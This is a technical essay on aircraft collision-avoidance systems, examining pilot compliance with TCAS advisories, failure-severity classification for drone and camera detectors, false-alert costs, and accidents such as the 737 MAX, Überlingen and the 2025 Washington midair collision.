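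The FAA's proposal would require drones to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in the busiest controlled airspace (classes B and C) and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, such aircraft would generally have to give way to the drone unless they were taking off or landing. In *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), the January notice that reopened the proposal for comment, the FAA reports that more than half of about 3,100 comments discussed the right-of-way rules. Many commenters doubted that crewed aircraft could yield to drones in practice. Others objected that the detection equipment was too expensive and its safety value unproven, and many wanted low-flying crewed aircraft to broadcast their position instead.

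Cima and colleagues assumed that the other aircraft would not prevent a collision. The FAA's proposal assumes that it would, wherever a crewed aircraft not broadcasting its position has to yield to a drone. A glider pilot over open country would have to spot and avoid a small drone, while the drone might be unable to detect the glider. In that case the automatic manoeuvre would do nothing, and the pilot's lookout would again be the only protection.

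Coordination between drones and other aircraft is also unfinished. The FAA wants a new technology that lets them exchange information in both directions, but GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found that the agency had not identified specific actions for developing it, such as defining clear roles. Without a data link like TCAS II's, a drone that manoeuvres automatically could move in the same direction as the piloted aircraft it is meant to avoid.

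## Whether pilots notice threats and respond as the classification assumes

Supporters of pilot advisory expect the pilot to catch what the detector misses, while supporters of an automatic manoeuvre think the pilot is the most likely to fail. Researchers can measure much of what the two sides disagree about. The milder failure classes for advisory systems are justified only if crews respond correctly to alerts and still spot traffic by eye when there is no alert.

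### When engineers may count on the crew

Regulation 25.1309, in both the American and European rules for large aeroplanes, requires the aircraft to give the crew information about unsafe system conditions so that they can correct them. Engineers may take credit for the correction if the crew recognise the problem, have time to act and need no exceptional skill or strength. EASA's guidance on the rule adds that the correction must not put other safety-related tasks at risk.

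A camera detector that warns the pilot when it fails meets these conditions fairly easily, because the warning prompts the pilot to look outside. If it fails without a warning, nothing in the cockpit changes, so the failure does not meet the condition on recognition and engineers cannot claim credit for a crew response. The less severe classification of this failure in an advisory system depends instead on the pilot's ordinary lookout, and the conditions for crew action do not test how good that lookout is.

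### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had a function whose severity class depended on a wrong assumption about pilots. The function, MCAS, moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as major because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the movement, pull back, correct it with the trim switches and, if it continued, cut power to the stabiliser motor. With that rating, Boeing did not have to do the more detailed failure analysis that a higher class would have required, and MCAS acted on one sensor at a time.

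In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on two airliners, in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both crashed, killing 346 people in total. The same readings also set off speed and altitude alerts and a stall warning that shook the captain's control column. The Ethiopian crew cut power to the stabiliser's motor, but they were flying too fast to move the stabiliser back by hand.

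The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without simulating the sensor fault that triggered the other alerts in the accidents. The test pilots therefore had one clear problem to recognise, rather than the several that the accident crews faced at once. A congressional inquiry later found that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

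Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors, to activate only once per event, and never to push harder than a pilot can counter by pulling back. The FAA required simulator training before pilots flew the aircraft again. A December 2020 US law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a pilot's command. The NTSB asked the FAA to develop better methods for checking assumptions about how pilots respond.

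MCAS moved the aircraft by itself and left the pilot to notice and stop it, so it resembles an automatic avoidance manoeuvre with an override more than a traffic display. For traffic displays, the main lesson of the accidents is that pilots in tests must face the failure with the same cues they would have in flight. A silent loss of the detector gives no cues, so a pilot who knows the test involves a failed detector is already better informed than a real crew would be.

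### How often crews follow resolution advisories

An aircraft's transponder reports each resolution advisory (RA) to ground radar. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used these reports to study crews in the busiest part of European airspace over 12 months and more than nine million flight hours. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* is the EUROCONTROL study that Airbus cited in its case for automation. The researchers discarded RAs shorter than 8 seconds, because they may give a pilot no chance to respond, and analysed 1,176 initial RAs.

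The stricter of two tests for compliance depends only on whether the aircraft has reached the commanded vertical speed, within a small margin. By that measure, 38% of crews were complying after 8 seconds and 55% after 12.

The other method allows for a reaction time of five seconds and an acceleration of 0.25 g, which changes vertical speed by about 483 feet per minute every second. Suppose a pilot in level flight receives an RA to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. After 8 seconds, the pilot has had three seconds to accelerate and could be climbing at 1,448 feet per minute. The method then subtracts a tolerance of 300 feet per minute, so any climb faster than 1,148 counts as following the RA, up to a limit for excessive responses. For a pilot who was descending at 1,000 feet per minute, the threshold is a climb of only 148. Even with these allowances, only 55% of crews were following the RA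 after 8 seconds.

| RA | Number | Followed | Too weak | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% | 4% |
| Level off, usually from a descent | 282 | 69% | 23% | 3% | 0% | 5% |
| Level off, usually from a climb | 342 | 62% | 32% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| All | 894 | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% | 4% |

Airbus cites a slightly higher rate of correct responses, 58.7%. It classifies another 29.8% of responses as too weak and 11.5% as absent, excessive or opposite. These figures are close to the study's results for airlines alone, where 59% of crews followed the RA and 29.5% responded weakly. Business aircraft crews did worse, with 40% following the RA.

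Most level-off RAs go to aircraft that are already about to level off, so the crew has little to change. A command to climb or descend usually requires a change of path, and only about a third of crews followed one fully. In the European data, 27% of crews given such a command had done nothing or gone the wrong way after 8 seconds, compared with about 10% for all RAs. The SESAR simulation assumed that 20% of crews do not respond.

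Pilots who had not responded to a climb or descend RA within 8 seconds rarely did so later. Of 63 such pilots, 41 still had an active RA at 12 seconds. Only one of those 41 had begun to comply, and only weakly, while four had started to move the wrong way. A hazard assessment that treated these crews as merely slow would be inaccurate, because a few more seconds would have changed little.

Radar updates only every four seconds, so the timing is approximate. Onboard recorders would give better data. Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why crews failed to comply. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned in 2025 to add measures based on the more lenient method to the dashboard where member airlines compare their flight data.

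### Encounters in which pilots are least likely to respond

Radar data from the United States show a similar pattern. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, analysed 80,955 encounters from 2008 to 2016 that began with a command to climb or descend. They counted a pilot as responding if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, although the command is for 1,500 feet per minute. Pilots met this low standard in 56% of encounters, or 62% excluding approaches to parallel runways.

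A Bayesian network is a diagram of which quantities depend on which others, with a probability attached to each combination of values. In the network that Londner and Moss chose, the chance that a pilot responded depended on five quantities. The most influential were whether the aircraft was approaching parallel runways and whether the RA reversed the aircraft's current vertical motion. The others were the direction of the RA, the horizontal distance to the other aircraft and the current vertical speed. Outside parallel approaches, pilots obeyed 47% of RAs that reversed the aircraft's motion, and the paper's figures imply that they obeyed about 68% of the others.

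They then simulated nearly four million dangerous encounters. The estimated collision risk rose when they replaced an average response rate with one that depended on the encounter, because pilots were less likely than average to respond in the encounters that contributed most of the risk. An engineer who assumes the average rate therefore overestimates how often pilots will respond in those encounters.

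Ignoring an RA is not always dangerous, however. Londner and Moss cite an earlier analysis in which 51% of American RAs occurred while the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. US crews may also decline an RA if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can keep clear of it. Some of the responses counted as failures in both datasets were therefore probably sound decisions.

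Failing to respond is harder to excuse in the closest European encounters. In 38 cases with a single climb or descend RA, the aircraft passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, and pilots did not respond in 26 of them. When pilots ignored a climb RA, the vertical gap averaged 297 feet and was as small as 24 feet. When they followed one, it averaged 625 feet, but only two such cases met the criteria. The sample shows that some pilots ignored RAs even when the aircraft passed close together, but it exaggerates the share who did, because a crew that obeys often gains enough vertical separation to fall outside the sample.

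### Überlingen and conflicting instructions

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 were approaching each other at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft.

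Neither TCAS unit had broken down, so a list of equipment failures would not have included this accident. The German investigators also blamed the rules, which were incomplete and partly contradictory about which instruction took priority. International rules now clearly require pilots to follow the RA, and TCAS version 7.1 is better at reversing a command when one aircraft is not complying.

The Tupolev was already starting to descend when the resolution advisory (RA) to climb arrived. American pilots obeyed this kind of RA less than half the time. An autopilot coupled to TCAS would have started the climb without weighing the controller's instructions against the RA, but it would not have helped if the crew had trusted the controller enough to disconnect it.

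Conflicting instructions from air traffic control and TCAS remain a problem. IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022) lists obeying the controller among the main reasons pilots give for not following an RA. Others are being close to the ground, suspecting that TCAS has malfunctioned, misunderstanding the alert, and preferring their own manoeuvre.

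The same guidance describes a 2016 incident near Sudbury, Canada, in which two Dash 8 airliners received RAs. One captain manoeuvred against the command, which reduced the vertical separation, and the aircraft passed 0.4 nautical miles apart at the same altitude. The captain's company allowed the alternative manoeuvre. One airline's simulator training covered only commands to climb or descend and their reversals, so the captain had probably never practised the command to maintain vertical speed.

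### Why simulator pilots do better

Pilots in NASA's simulator look far more reliable. In *Assessing Helicopter Pilots' Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Performance with ACAS Xr*, Rorie, Smith and colleagues put six helicopter pilots in a full-motion simulator for 60 encounters each. Their average response time to RAs was between 1.1 and 4.1 seconds in all but one condition. They averaged 6.1 seconds when responding to a climb or descend RA in a hover with the simpler set of alerts, probably because they first had to press a button to leave hover mode.

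Even pilots who responded promptly did not always comply. In most conditions they deliberately departed from 11% to 18% of RAs, often because they wanted to climb or descend when the system told them to level off. In a hover with the fuller set of alerts, the figure was 46%, entirely because pilots stopped descending when they judged the ground too close. These refusals to keep descending count as non-compliance, but they may have been correct, because an automatic manoeuvre without good terrain data would have continued the descent.

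Rorie and Smith, in *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr*, reported no overridden RAs in a later test with two real helicopters. The test had 33 planned encounters, with RAs flown automatically in some and manually in others. The pilots had trained on representative encounters, the planned paths never crossed at the same height, and a safety pilot sat beside each test pilot. The result shows trained pilots can work with the system, but it is little evidence of how an unprepared crew would respond.

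Rorie and colleagues report that in earlier NASA studies of ACAS Xu, pilots at ground stations responded too slowly to meet the five-second limit until researchers simplified how they entered and uploaded manoeuvres and made turn commands change less often. A developer who relies on a remote pilot's response therefore also relies on the ground station.

Pilots' expectations explain much of the gap between simulator and airline results. In the European data, crews received about one initial RA per 7,000 flight hours, so an airline pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive one roughly every ten years. Each NASA pilot faced 60 conflicts in two days, knew that another was coming within minutes, and had no air traffic controller giving a different instruction. IATA and EUROCONTROL recommend introducing RAs as a surprise in training, which would recreate some of the difficulty that the NASA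 pilots did not face.

The studies also measured different things. NASA timed the start of the manoeuvre, while EUROCONTROL checked whether the aircraft had reached an adequate vertical speed. A pilot who moves the controls after two seconds but pulls too gently would do very well on NASA's measure but poorly on EUROCONTROL's. A hazard assessment needs evidence of vertical speed, since a climb that starts promptly but is too slow may not prevent a collision.

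### Losses that crews do not notice

Michalski and Drozdowski also looked for flights on which TCAS could not issue RAs because it was in a mode that gives only traffic advisories. Crews may select this mode after certain failures, such as the loss of an engine. In 14 days of airline traffic, 696 of 122,068 flights (0.6%) spent at least five minutes in this mode above about 10,000 feet.

The researchers believe that most of these crews selected the wrong mode by mistake. They note that a crew would probably notice TCAS in standby because the traffic display would be empty, whereas in advisory-only mode other aircraft still appear and everything looks normal. Of the 414 aircraft involved, 123 had the problem on more than one day and three had it on ten days. This repetition suggests a technical fault, probably one the crews did not know about, although a few aircraft may only have been reporting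 their mode incorrectly.

This is a concern for any display that merges camera detections with radio signals from other aircraft, as Ailumina Vista does. If the camera channel fails silently, aircraft with transponders remain on the screen, and the pilot has no reason to suspect that gliders are missing. The fault could then stay hidden for days instead of the one to ten hours used in the earlier calculations, making it much more likely to coincide with a threat.

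### How well pilots see traffic without help

Once the detector has failed without warning, only the pilot can spot an aircraft that has no transponder. In *Unalerted Air-to-Air Visual Acquisition* (1991), J. W. Andrews of MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested pilots who did not know that another aircraft would approach. They saw it in 36 of 64 encounters (56%), while pilots in comparable flights with traffic alerts saw it in 57 of 66 (86%).

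Pilots also need time to respond after they see another aircraft. The FAA has long taught them to allow 12.5 seconds from first sight to a change of path, including 5 seconds to recognise the collision course and 4 seconds to decide what to do. Two light aircraft closing head-on at a combined 240 knots cover 0.83 nautical miles in 12.5 seconds. At that distance, an 11-metre wingspan looks slightly narrower than the full Moon. An aircraft on a steady collision course also stays at the same point in the windscreen, so it lacks the movement that normally catches the eye.

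Andrews modelled the search by assuming that the chance of spotting an aircraft in any second is proportional to how large it appears, which means its visible area divided by the square of its distance. Adding up those chances as it approaches from far away at closing speed *v* gives the probability of having seen it by distance *r*:

*P* = 1 − exp(−*k* / (*v* × *r*))

The constant *k* is larger for bigger aircraft and for pilots who search harder. Suppose a pilot has a one-in-three chance of seeing an aircraft by 12.5 seconds before collision. If the closing speed doubles, the aircraft is twice as far away at that moment, so the exponent falls to a quarter of its value and the pilot's chance drops to about 10%.

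An alert that shows where to look makes each second of search about eight times as effective, according to Andrews. In the example, this would raise the one-in-three chance to 96%. The gain in the flight tests was smaller because the formula leaves out haze, late alerts and the parts of the cockpit that block the view. A working detector can still help a great deal because its alerts show the pilot where to look. A general warning that the detector has failed is a poor substitute because it tells the pilot to search but not where.

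### Whether a reliable aid reduces lookout

Cima and colleagues assumed that a crew with the detector stays as alert to traffic as a crew without it. Laboratory experiments on other monitoring tasks give reason to doubt this. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly a simple simulated mission while watching gauges. Some had an aid that announced important events. The students knew that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

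The aid failed to announce six events that were visible on the gauges. Students with the aid caught 59% of them, while students without it caught 97%. This is close to an unindicated loss, in which pilots can still find the information by looking but don't get the usual prompt.

Workload and constant reliability seem to make the effect worse. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave participants three tasks at once, one of which was to monitor an automatic system for failures. Participants caught about 33% of the failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it switched between high and low. When monitoring was their only task, they caught nearly all of the failures.

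The participants were not pilots watching a real sky, and professional training may protect against some of this. But in a related study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), professional pilots still missed about 55% of the events that their automation did not announce. That study had no group working without automation, so it cannot show how many of those misses the automation caused.

A developer could test the assumption directly by having pilots fly with the display for several months, then disabling it on some flights without telling them. Researchers would compare how often these pilots saw staged traffic with how often pilots who had never used the display saw it. The comparison would have to include busy flights, since the laboratory effect almost vanished when people had only one task.

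### An unindicated loss reclassified

For commuter aeroplanes, moving from catastrophic to the milder advisory class, hazardous, allows an unindicated loss with a threat present to happen 100 times as often (10⁻⁷ per flight hour instead of 10⁻⁹). If every missed threat led to a collision, the pilot would have to see 99 threats in 100 to keep the number of collisions the same and so justify the milder class. This calculation is an illustration, not a recognised method of classification, because the FAA does not accept calculated failure rates for crews.

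Andrews's pilots saw 56% of threats. If a reliable aid reduced lookout in the same proportion as in the experiment by Skitka and colleagues (from 97% to 59%), pilots would see 34%. The table gives the highest rate at which loss of the aid could coincide with a threat while keeping collisions at 10⁻⁹ per hour.

| Assumption about the pilot | Threats missed | Permitted rate per flight hour | Compared with no pilot |
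|---|---|---|---|
| Lookout good enough for the hazardous class | 1% | 10⁻⁷ | 100 times |
| Looks out as well as without the detector | 44% | 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.3 times |
| Looks out less because of the detector | 66% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 times |
| Looks out less, counting only the additional misses | 22% | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.5 times |

The last row counts only the additional misses, because supporters of the advisory role could argue that the detector should not be blamed for threats an unaided pilot would have missed anyway. The factor is higher on this count but still far below 100. Help from the other aircraft's pilot does not raise it to 100 either. If each pilot independently saw 56% of threats, both would miss about 19%, and the permitted rate would rise only about fivefold.

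On these figures, an unindicated loss with a threat present would be catastrophic in both the advisory and fully autonomous roles. An unindicated loss without a threat would move to a more severe class as well, because its milder classification also depended on the pilot's lookout.

| Unindicated loss of detection | Published advisory class | Illustrative advisory class | Published class for full autonomy |
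|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | Major | Hazardous | Hazardous |
| Threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |

These classes would follow whether or not the detector made pilots less watchful, because unaided lookout was never good enough to justify a factor of 100. For the lightest aeroplanes, the two limits differ by a factor of ten, so the pilot would need to see 90% of threats, which is still well above what Andrews measured.

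Nothing here changes the classes for a false track, since even a pilot who has stopped scanning the sky may still notice the ground.

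## What false and needless alerts cost a crew and an automatic system

When a detector reports an aircraft that isn't there, the report distracts a crew using the detector as an aid and may reduce their trust in it. An automatic system manoeuvres in response to the same report. Cima and colleagues rated the worst result of such a manoeuvre as catastrophic. For false alerts shown to a crew, they deferred mainly to separate certification rules, which address the crew's workload and how the crew will respond to the next real alert.

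### How workload enters a severity class

In its severity classes, the FAA counts extra work for the crew as a harm in itself, from a slight increase (minor) to a workload that makes their work unreliable (hazardous). No formula converts seconds or button presses into these grades, so engineers and test pilots must judge them. The FAA's guidance on cockpit alerts, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), recommends evaluations with pilots of varied backgrounds, who should experience the alerts singly and in combination. The evaluators look at workload, confusion and potential for error.

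How serious a false alert is depends on when it comes. In cruise, a false traffic alert makes the pilots search the sky for a few seconds. On final approach, the same alert competes for their attention with the runway, the airspeed and the descent path, which is why Cima and colleagues classified a detector that keeps running near the ground as major.

The harm from false alerts also accumulates. The FAA warns that frequent false or nuisance alerts increase workload, reduce the crew's confidence in the system and may lead them to ignore a real alert. A developer who classifies each alert separately could correctly rate every false one as minor and still produce a display that pilots disregard. An alert that the crew ignores protects them no better than no alert at all, and Cima and colleagues rated an unindicated loss of detection with a threat present as hazardous.

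### What the alerting rule requires

Regulation 25.1322 divides cockpit alerts on large aeroplanes into warnings, cautions and advisories, in decreasing order of urgency. Warnings and cautions must attract attention through at least two senses, usually with a light and a sound, so even a needless one takes the pilot's attention.

The rule also requires designers to minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts and to prevent the system from presenting inappropriate or unnecessary ones. If a fault in the alerting system sets off an alert that interferes with flying the aircraft, the crew must have a way to silence it that a pilot could not operate by accident or habit. The FAA does not accept pulling a circuit breaker as the main way to do this. EASA's *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility* includes the matching European text.

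Regulation 25.1322 sets no maximum rate for false alerts. A developer of a camera detector must therefore argue that its false alert rate is low enough, whereas a developer of TCAS II has a numerical limit for false resolution advisories.

Pilots who can silence an alert may do so too readily. AVweb's *FAA Issues Notice Warning Pilots Not To Silence TAWS Alerts* describes how terrain warning systems produce nuisance alerts when pilots deliberately fly low, which leads some pilots to switch the sound off. If the weather then worsens, they can fly a working aircraft into the ground. A pilot who silenced a camera detector near a busy airfield and forgot to restore it would be in much the same position as after an unindicated loss of the detector, although no equipment had failed. The FAA's alerting guidance addresses this by calling for a clear indication for as long as an alert is manually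 inhibited.

### What people do when alarms are often wrong

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, interrupted students with alarms during a demanding task. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were genuine. For about 90% of the students, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were genuine. When only a quarter of alarms are genuine, people who respond this way and cannot tell genuine alarms from false ones will ignore about three-quarters of the genuine ones. In a similar laboratory study, *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995), Getty, Swets and colleagues found that people also responded more slowly when fewer of the warnings were genuine.

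Evidence from air traffic controllers is less clear. Their conflict alert sounds and flashes when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), discusses an analysis of 607 such alerts in her testimony to Congress (Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). An estimated 81% to 87% of conflict alerts are nuisances, and controllers near airports did not respond to 44% of those in the sample. None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error. When controllers did act, they usually did so before the alert began.

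Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, looked for the same effect among en route air traffic controllers. Of 495 alerts, 45% were false, and the rate ranged from 28% to 58% across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no sign that they ignored genuine ones or responded more slowly.

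The controllers could check each alert against a radar picture, while the students had little except the alarm. A pilot with a camera detector is somewhere between the two. The pilot can look where the display points, but seeing nothing there is only weak evidence that the alert was false, because a real aircraft may be too small to see. A false alert therefore often leaves the pilot unsure whether an aircraft is there.

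Alerts about real aircraft can also reduce pilots' trust. In an earlier NASA simulation, remote pilots complained that ACAS Xu changed its commanded headings too often. Smith and Rorie, in *Helicopter Pilot Evaluations of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xr*, warn that such changes could make pilots disregard commands to turn.

### Why most alerts can be false even when false alerts are rare

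Suppose a detector finds 95% of threats and gives one false alert in 20 flight hours. If it examines the sky six times a second, as Daedalean's does, it produces one false alert for every 432,000 examinations. Even at this low rate, the detector's value to the crew depends on how often threats occur.

If threats occur *t* times per hour, the detector finds a share *s* of them, and false alerts occur *f* times per hour, the share of alerts that are genuine is:

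*st* / (*st* + *f*)

The table applies the FAA's assumed threat rates for TCAS II (one threat every 10 hours near airports and one every 200 hours en route) to the detector described above and to a stricter version. The stricter version has a higher confidence threshold for reporting an aircraft. It detects only 80% of threats but gives one false alert in 200 hours. The detector's figures are invented for illustration.

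| Detector and airspace | Threats per 1,000 hours | Genuine alerts | False alerts | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, terminal | 100 | 95 | 50 | 66% |
| Sensitive, en route | 5 | 4.75 | 50 | 9% |
| Strict, terminal | 100 | 80 | 5 | 94% |
| Strict, en route | 5 | 4 | 5 | 44% |

The sensitive detector performs equally well in both kinds of airspace, but two-thirds of its alerts are genuine near airports, compared with one in eleven en route. For nine in ten en-route alerts to be genuine, it would have to give no more than one false alert in about 1,900 hours.

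If pilots matched their response rate to the share of alerts that were genuine, as the students did, then during en route flight they would respond to about 0.4 threats per 1,000 hours with the sensitive detector and 1.8 with the strict one. The strict detector would therefore protect them better, even though it misses more threats. Real pilots would probably do better with both, since glancing outside takes little effort and they know that a collision would kill them.

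Unlike a pilot, who may lose trust in the alerts, a flight computer would act on every detection. Per 1,000 hours, it would respond to 4.75 threats and make 50 needless manoeuvres with the sensitive detector, compared with 4 threats and 5 needless manoeuvres with the strict one. The best setting for a pilot's display is therefore unlikely to be the best one for an autonomous aircraft, even if both use the same network.

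### Fewer needless commands, and the price

TCAS II seldom reports an aircraft that isn't there. Most of its unwanted RAs concern real aircraft that are about to level off safely. *Softening Level-Offs* (Rosenkrans, 2011) cites Airbus as saying that these account for more than half of all RAs in Europe. They occur because the computer has no data on the altitude the crew has selected, so it calculates as if a climb or descent will continue.

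*The Airbus TCAS Alert Prevention (TCAP)* (Botargues, 2012) gives the example of an A320 climbing at 2,800 feet per minute towards 13,000 feet while an A340 descends at 2,200 feet per minute towards 14,000. Their vertical closing speed is 5,000 feet per minute, so when 2,400 feet separate them, they would reach the same height in 29 seconds if neither levelled off. At these altitudes TCAS II issues an RA when less than 30 seconds remain, so both crews receive one although both are flying exactly as cleared.

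Pilots can prevent this by slowing the last part of a climb or descent to about 1,500 feet per minute, but Botargues reports that they rarely do. If a TA appears as the aircraft approaches its selected altitude, TCAP makes the autopilot reduce the vertical speed early, with an acceleration of 0.15 g. When a pilot is flying by hand, the flight director guides the pilot to do the same.

In European simulations, TCAP prevented more than 95% of the RAs caused by level-offs, enough to roughly halve the total. Only one of the two aircraft needs to have it. An aircraft using it takes about 40 seconds longer to reach the selected altitude. TCAP is itself an automatic response to an alert that may be needless, but a mistake does very little harm because the aircraft is only late in reaching an altitude the controller has already approved.

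ACAS Xa issues fewer needless alerts because its optimisation penalises each alert, so the system waits when it is safe to do so. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compares it with TCAS II in simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. ACAS Xa issued about 60% fewer RAs and improved safety by 16% to 24% when pilots followed their RAs, and by about 47% when one of the two pilots did not.

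The tradeoff is that ACAS Xa gives no command in some encounters where TCAS II would. ACAS Xa issued an RA in 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS II. In the additional encounters without an RA, the aircraft converged very slowly, and EUROCONTROL found no harm to safety overall. ACAS Xa's TA also gave less than five seconds' notice in 104 encounters with unequipped aircraft, compared with 71 for TCAS II. EUROCONTROL wants training to prepare pilots for both differences. A pilot who expects an RA in every close pass might otherwise conclude that the system has failed.

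### Where TCAS II stays silent

Designers chose to withhold alerts altogether when an aircraft is close to the ground, because aircraft near an airport often pass close to one another in normal operations and a command to descend could be dangerous. The FAA gives the following heights above the ground for TCAS II.

| What TCAS II withholds | Climbing, below | Descending, below |
|---|---|---|
| RAs to descend faster | 1,650 ft | 1,450 ft |
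| RAs to descend | 1,200 ft | 1,000 ft |
| All RAs | 1,100 ft | 900 ft |
| Spoken TAs | 600 ft | 400 ft |

The NTSB investigator Caleb Wagner describes the limits for resolution advisories (RAs) as a trade-off to minimise nuisance alerts (Wagner, 2026, in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*). ACAS Xa has the same limits. The version of ACAS Xr that NASA tested withheld commands to descend below 750 feet, and in one of its two configurations pilots were expected to switch off all RAs when approaching to land.

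### The Washington collision of January 2025

On the night of 29 January 2025, a regional jet operating as American Airlines Flight 5342 was turning to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington when it collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, far below the height at which TCAS II stops issuing resolution advisories.

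The jet's TCAS II gave a TA 19 seconds before the collision, when the jet was about 450 feet above the ground and one nautical mile from the helicopter. No RA could follow. The airline's rules, based on FAA guidance, required the crew to look for the traffic but did not allow them to manoeuvre on a TA alone.

The two pilots had little attention to spare. The captain was flying the turn towards the runway by hand while controlling speed and descent. The first officer had to check that the approach was stable and was probably also watching an airliner take off on a crossing runway. The spoken alert was "traffic, traffic", so the pilots had to check a display to learn where to look. For nine seconds after the alert, city lights surrounded the helicopter as seen from the jet. Homendy reports that the pilots reacted about one second before impact.

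The crew may also have expected a resolution advisory (RA) if the danger grew. NTSB investigators asked five of the airline's pilots about the height limits on RAs, and only one knew the limit that applied (Bramble (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*). A pilot who does not know the limit could take the absence of an RA as reassurance.

Needless alerts had also become routine in the control tower. In the half-hour before the collision, the conflict alert could be heard in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions. It looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was. When it sounded for the jet and the Black Hawk, the controller finished an exchange with another helicopter and then, about six seconds after the alert, asked the Black Hawk's crew whether they could see the jet. They said they could, but they had probably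 identified the wrong aircraft.

As at Überlingen, TCAS II worked as designed. A missing RA is a hazardous failure condition if a fault caused it but normal operation if the height limit did, although the crew lacks the same help in both cases. Engineers can see the downside of such a limit only if they assess the system's intended behaviour as well as its faults.

The NTSB simulated the accident with changes to the equipment:

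- With ACAS Xa on the jet, the TA would have come eight seconds earlier, but there would still have been no RA.
- With ACAS Xa modified to issue RAs down to 300 feet, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90%.
- With a developmental version of ACAS Xr on the helicopter, the risk fell by more than 50%, without any change to the jet's limits.
- With alerts based on ADS-B, the jet's crew would have received warnings 59 and 35 seconds before the collision, including the helicopter's direction and distance.

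These results come from one encounter that ended in a collision, so they cannot show how many needless RAs a lower limit would cause on ordinary approaches. Between October 2021 and December 2024, aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically some 15,000 times, or about 390 times a month, without colliding. TCAS II bases its alerts on more than distance, so most of these encounters would not have triggered an RA. But RAs in even a small fraction of them would mean many broken-off approaches in crowded airspace.

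### What has changed since

The NTSB asked the FAA to study whether it could safely lower the limits in ACAS Xa, and to require the change only if the study supported it. It also recommended ACAS X for new and existing airliners, ACAS Xr for helicopters in the busiest airspace once a standard exists, and spoken TAs that indicate where pilots should look. It wanted controllers' alerts to distinguish severe conflicts from mild ones.

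The FAA removed the stretch of helicopter route near the runway from its charts in March 2025. Legislation took longer, and the House and Senate still had competing bills in July 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). Leaders of four committees reached a final agreement on 7 December (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*). By 2031, the bill would require equipment that receives ADS-B broadcasts and alerts the crew (Blair, 2026, *Congressional leaders reach bipartisan aviation safety deal following deadly 2025 crash*). It would apply to military and civilian aircraft in crowded airspace, and it was awaiting a vote when Scripps News published *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026).

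This equipment informs pilots and leaves the manoeuvre to them. It would give them more time than a TCAS II traffic advisory, but an alert a minute ahead will more often involve an aircraft that later turns away. Designers will have to keep such alerts rare enough that pilots still take them seriously.

### False commands near Washington in March 2025

The Washington Times (2025) reported that on the morning of 1 March, a month after the collision, crews on at least a dozen flights approaching the same airport received alerts about aircraft that did not exist. Some crews broke off their landings and circled back, and one pilot described having to "dive a little bit". Another crew received an alert at roughly 1,200 feet, according to AirlineGeeks' *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*.

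In a letter from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), two senior members counted ten false RAs and three aborted landings during the first week of March. They wrote that the FAA had traced the alerts to counter-drone equipment that the Secret Service had operated outside agreed radio limits. Senator Ted Cruz said the alerts came from Secret Service and Navy tests that used a frequency similar to the one TCAS uses (Funk (2025), *Secret Service anti-drone test accidentally sent D.C. flights urgent cockpit alerts*). The Secret Service denied running tests on 1 March (FLYING, *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*).

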